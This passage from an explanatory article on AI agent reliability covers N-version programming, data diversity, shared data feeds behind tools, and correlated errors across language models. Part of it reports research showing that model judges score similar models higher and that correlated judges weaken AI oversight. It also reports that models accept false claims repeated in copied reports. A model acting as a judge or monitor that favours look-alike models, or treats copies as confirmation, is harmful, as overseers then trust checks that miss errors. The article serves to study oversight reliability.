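Giving each tool some leeway at the limit does not help. If both tools waived approval for amounts up to 264.01 dollars, amounts close to 264.01 would cause the same problem. Knight and Leveson faced a similar difficulty in their experiment, because rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier trial of the radar program. They gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers, which reduced the problem but made the programs slightly more alike.

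A simpler option is for the agent's developer to compare the amounts first, choose one and then apply the approval rule once. With three tools, the median is a good choice. If at most one tool is wrong, the median is either a correct amount or lies between two correct ones. The median of 261.60, 264.00 and 264.02, for example, is 264.00.

A developer cannot take the median of free-text outputs. An exact comparison would almost always raise a false alarm, because two tools may summarise the travel policy correctly in quite different words. The developer can instead compare the parts that should agree, such as the spending limit for hotels. A language model could compare the full texts, but like any model judge, it would raise some false alarms and miss some errors.

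### Asking the same tool in a different way

If no second tool is available, the developer can vary the request. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight propose running the same program on a re-expressed input, one that differs in form but should lead to the same answer. They reason that many faults affect only a few inputs, so a slightly different input may avoid them.

Ammann and Knight tested this on the programs from the 1986 experiment. When a program failed on an input, they changed the input slightly and tried again. Littlewood and colleagues report that the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. They also describe Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only in a particular machine state and the second copy was in a different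 state.

The table shows how re-expression might work for the expense agent's tools.

| Fault in the tool | Re-expressed request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It reads "1,240" euros as 1.24 | Send "1240" | Correct |
| It cuts lists of claims off at 50 | Search one month at a time | Complete, if no month has more than 50 claims |
| It uses yesterday's rate | Convert 100 and 140 euros separately | 109.00 + 152.60 = 261.60, still wrong |
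| It divides by the rate | Convert 100 and 140 euros separately | 90.91 + 127.27 = 218.18, still wrong |

So data diversity can help with faults that depend on the details of a request, but not with those that affect every request equally. It requires only one extra call but, like any repeated call, is safe only for tools that read data.

### A complex tool and a simple one

A second component can also be much simpler than the first. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, examine systems in which one component is too complex to be free of faults, while the other is simple enough that it might be. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler; it is hard-wired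 and does not depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down.

Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex component fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault at all. The argument goes as follows:

1. If the simple component is perfect, it always brings the system to a safe state. The system can therefore fail only if the complex component fails and the simple one is imperfect.
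2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple component fails every time the complex one does.
3. The simple component either has a fault or does not, whichever demand arrives. Knowing that it has one does not change the probability that the complex component fails on this demand.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails with a probability of at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

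For two ordinary components, multiplying the failure probabilities is wrong because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. Here *p*_B is not a rate of failure on demands, so the difficulty of a demand does not affect it. If *p*_A is 0.001 and an assessor puts *p*_B at 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

This assumes that somebody knows the two probabilities. In practice *p*_B is a judgement based on evidence such as a formal proof, a very simple design and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby add that an assessor's doubts about the two components may be linked. An assessor who suspects that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, for instance, should raise both probabilities.

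An expense system could have a short program that holds a claim if the amount differs from the card statement by more than one dollar. Holding the claim is the safe state. If the currency tool is wrong by more than a dollar on 1% of requests, and the developer estimates a 5% chance that the short program is faulty, the chance that a claim goes through with such an error is at most 0.05%. The bound does not cover correct claims that the program holds by mistake, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.

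The simple component also has to be perfect at the whole job, not just part of it. A range test that accepts 240 to 288 dollars may have flawless code and still accept a wrong value of 261.60. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, call such a test a partial checker, because its specification lets some errors through. The product of the two probabilities does not bound the probability of those errors.

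Popov and Strigini observe that engineers argue about N-version programming but accept checkers as obviously good practice, perhaps because they are simpler and seem to work differently from the programs they check. But an ordinary checker can't be assumed perfect and, like a second version, may fail on the same requests as the main program. Its coverage also depends on that program, since a different program makes different errors. A range test that caught nearly every mistake of a tool that confused cents with dollars may catch none from a replacement whose only fault is an outdated rate, so the developer has to measure the test's coverage again whenever the tool changes.

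## How independent are the tools and models an agent can turn to?

Two tools can check each other only if they fail on different requests. A developer can rarely tell from outside whether they do. For example, two currency services with different names and programmers may buy their rates from the same company.

### One feed behind several tools

On the evening of 3 July 2017, several financial websites showed Alphabet, eBay and other Nasdaq-listed companies with the same share price, $123.47 (Fortune, 2017). The figure was test data. According to BloombergQuint's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017), Google got its wrong prices from a data partner, which had received them from Nasdaq, and Yahoo published them too. Nasdaq's own website still showed the correct prices. An agent that compared Google's price with Yahoo's could have found that the two wrong prices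 matched.

Exchange rates have the same weakness. On 5 February 2024, Google showed 6.24 Malaysian ringgit to the dollar, while the central bank recorded trading between 4.7480 and 4.7630 (Business Today, *BNM Claims Google Published Inaccurate MYR Exchange Rates*, 2024). Google published another wrong rate on 15 March and attributed it to an outside supplier (Free Malaysia Today, *Google Malaysia says sorry over erroneous USD-ringgit exchange rate*, 2024). Any other service using the same supplier could have repeated the error.

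Separate search tools can also depend on one index, the stored copy of the web that a search engine searches. When Microsoft's Bing failed on 23 May 2024, DuckDuckGo and ChatGPT's search also failed because they use Bing's API, as 9to5Mac's *Bing down for many; Copilot, DuckDuckGo, and ChatGPT search too* (2024) reported. An agent can notice an outage, but if the index holds an old copy of a page, every search tool that relies on it may return the same outdated answer without a warning.

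### Copies that look like confirmation

Web pages can also be copies of each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared the wording of 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed reuse. The true share is probably higher, because the comparison missed all 600 test copies that language models had reworded.

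They then tested whether models treat copies as extra evidence. Each model judged 80 false claims about invented people, so it had no prior knowledge to use. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
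| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models became far more credulous when they saw copies, and the note did not significantly change that. Removing the copies before the model reads them is safer. In a test with real articles and inserted claims, doing so cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from more than half to 9%.

Finished answers can also cite copies of the same source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited web addresses led back to a single origin, so the extra citations added no support.

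*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict test of independence that traces each piece of evidence back to its original sources. Two pieces are independent only if each has at least one acceptable original source and they share none. Two currency tools that use the same bank feed fail this test, and so do two tools whose suppliers do not disclose their feeds.

### How often language models make the same mistake

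Language models can share sources through their training data or the pages they search. In early 2024, a team at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two research preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all treating it as real that April. An agent that asked all three whether the condition was real would have received three confirmations that all originated with the same team.

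This matters because an agent may rely on several models at once. Some tools are language models, sub-agents often run the same model as the main agent, and a judge model may come from the same family.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both answered wrongly and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

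| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree on them more often than random choice predicts. But agreement on a wrong answer misleads anyone who relies on a vote among models, whatever its cause. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

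Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and *c*_exp is what that probability would be if the models kept their accuracies but made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of zero therefore means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. With independent mistakes, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42.

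Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models, comparing only models from different developers, and found that it was higher among more accurate models. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accounting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

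Newer models share errors as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

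which gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4, for these three. This number describes how much statistical information the votes contain. It does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Running one model several times adds even less. When small models estimated unknown quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), their errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. By the same formula, 30 sub-agents that run one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and 30 that each run a different model are equivalent to about 1.65.

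A majority vote among models can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. Pairwise correlations are not enough to work out how often all the models in a group fail together, because groups of three or more can have the same pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure. Even when every model is wrong, the agent may notice a problem because their answers differ.

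The overlap between models is sometimes weak. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) across 62 tasks between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the test. Among a group of weaker models, the average correlation was 0.90. The overlap between two models evidently depends on the task, so a developer cannot look it up in a general ranking.

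### Programs written by language models

An agent can also write its own tools, and a developer could have several models each write a conversion program and compare the results. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this idea in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by giving Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 combinations, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

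On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the expected 115 or so if the failures had been independent. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

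Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures threefold, from 387 to 131, compared with about 19-fold among the student programs of 1986. Even the threefold figure overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. The published counts can be explained simply if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any trio with at least two of those programs would then fail on all 419, and nearly every other trio would never fail.

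A developer who wants programs that make different mistakes could vary the model, the language or the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They calculated how much reliability a vote of three programs would gain if the programs failed independently, and what share of that gain the vote achieved.

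| What varies | Same for all three programs | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most and changing the prompt barely helped, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The stronger models in this experiment shared fewer failures with others, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share.

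### When every tool answers the wrong question

Independent tools still return the same wrong answer if the agent sends them all the same wrong request. Suppose the agent misreads the hotel bill as 204 euros. Three currency tools with separate feeds and programs all return 224.40 dollars, and each has correctly converted the amount it was given.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of models that write and test software, describes the same limit for groups of models. A group of any size judges the work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. Sub-agents are in this position when the main agent writes their instructions. If the main agent tells five sub-agents to check a conversion of 204 euros, they can all truthfully report that the conversion is correct, even if the instructions contain a mistake.

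To catch the mistake, a check has to use information from before the call. The developer can have a separate program extract the total from the original bill, or compare the finished claim with the card statement. A second model that reads the bill might misread it too, but it could detect the error, while the currency tools cannot.

### Choosing sources that differ

A second source can still be useful when its errors are correlated with the first's, because the two don't always make the same errors. Chen compared groups of different models of similar quality with repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data.

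Hossain and colleagues found that leading commercial models' errors overlap very little with those of much smaller models that anyone can download (average correlation 0.07). When they added five of the small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

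Using a model from a different family does not guarantee different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the existing judge than one from the same family. Replacing the judge with the arrangement that shared the fewest errors with it gained 10.0 points, while using the one that shared the most gained 3.0, although the experiment compared only six arrangements.

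A different kind of source may help more than another supplier of the same kind, because it can go wrong in different ways. The evidence is mostly from individual cases. Nasdaq's website was right when the resellers were wrong, and the Malaysian central bank's record showed that Google's rate was wrong. But people recognised these errors because an official record contradicted them, so the cases do not show how often official records are wrong. The findings on Colombian law suggest the same, since they lead to a recommendation to ground answers in sources instead of relying on consensus among models.

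For the expense agent, a developer could compare possible pairs by what they have in common:

| First source | Second source | What they share | Error that both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency tool | Another tool with the same bank feed | The feed and the agent's request | A wrong rate in the feed |
| Currency tool | The central bank's published rate, multiplied in ordinary code | The agent's request | A bill misread as 204 euros |
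| Currency tool | Card statement | The payment itself | A hotel that charged too much |
| A model's summary of the travel policy | Another model's summary | The document and much of the training data | A misreading that both models find natural |
| A model's summary of the travel policy | A text search for the spending limit | The document | An outdated copy of the policy |

To fill in the third column, the developer has to ask suppliers where their data come from. To compare two models, the developer can run both on past requests with known answers and count the requests on which both fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating this measurement whenever a supplier updates a model.
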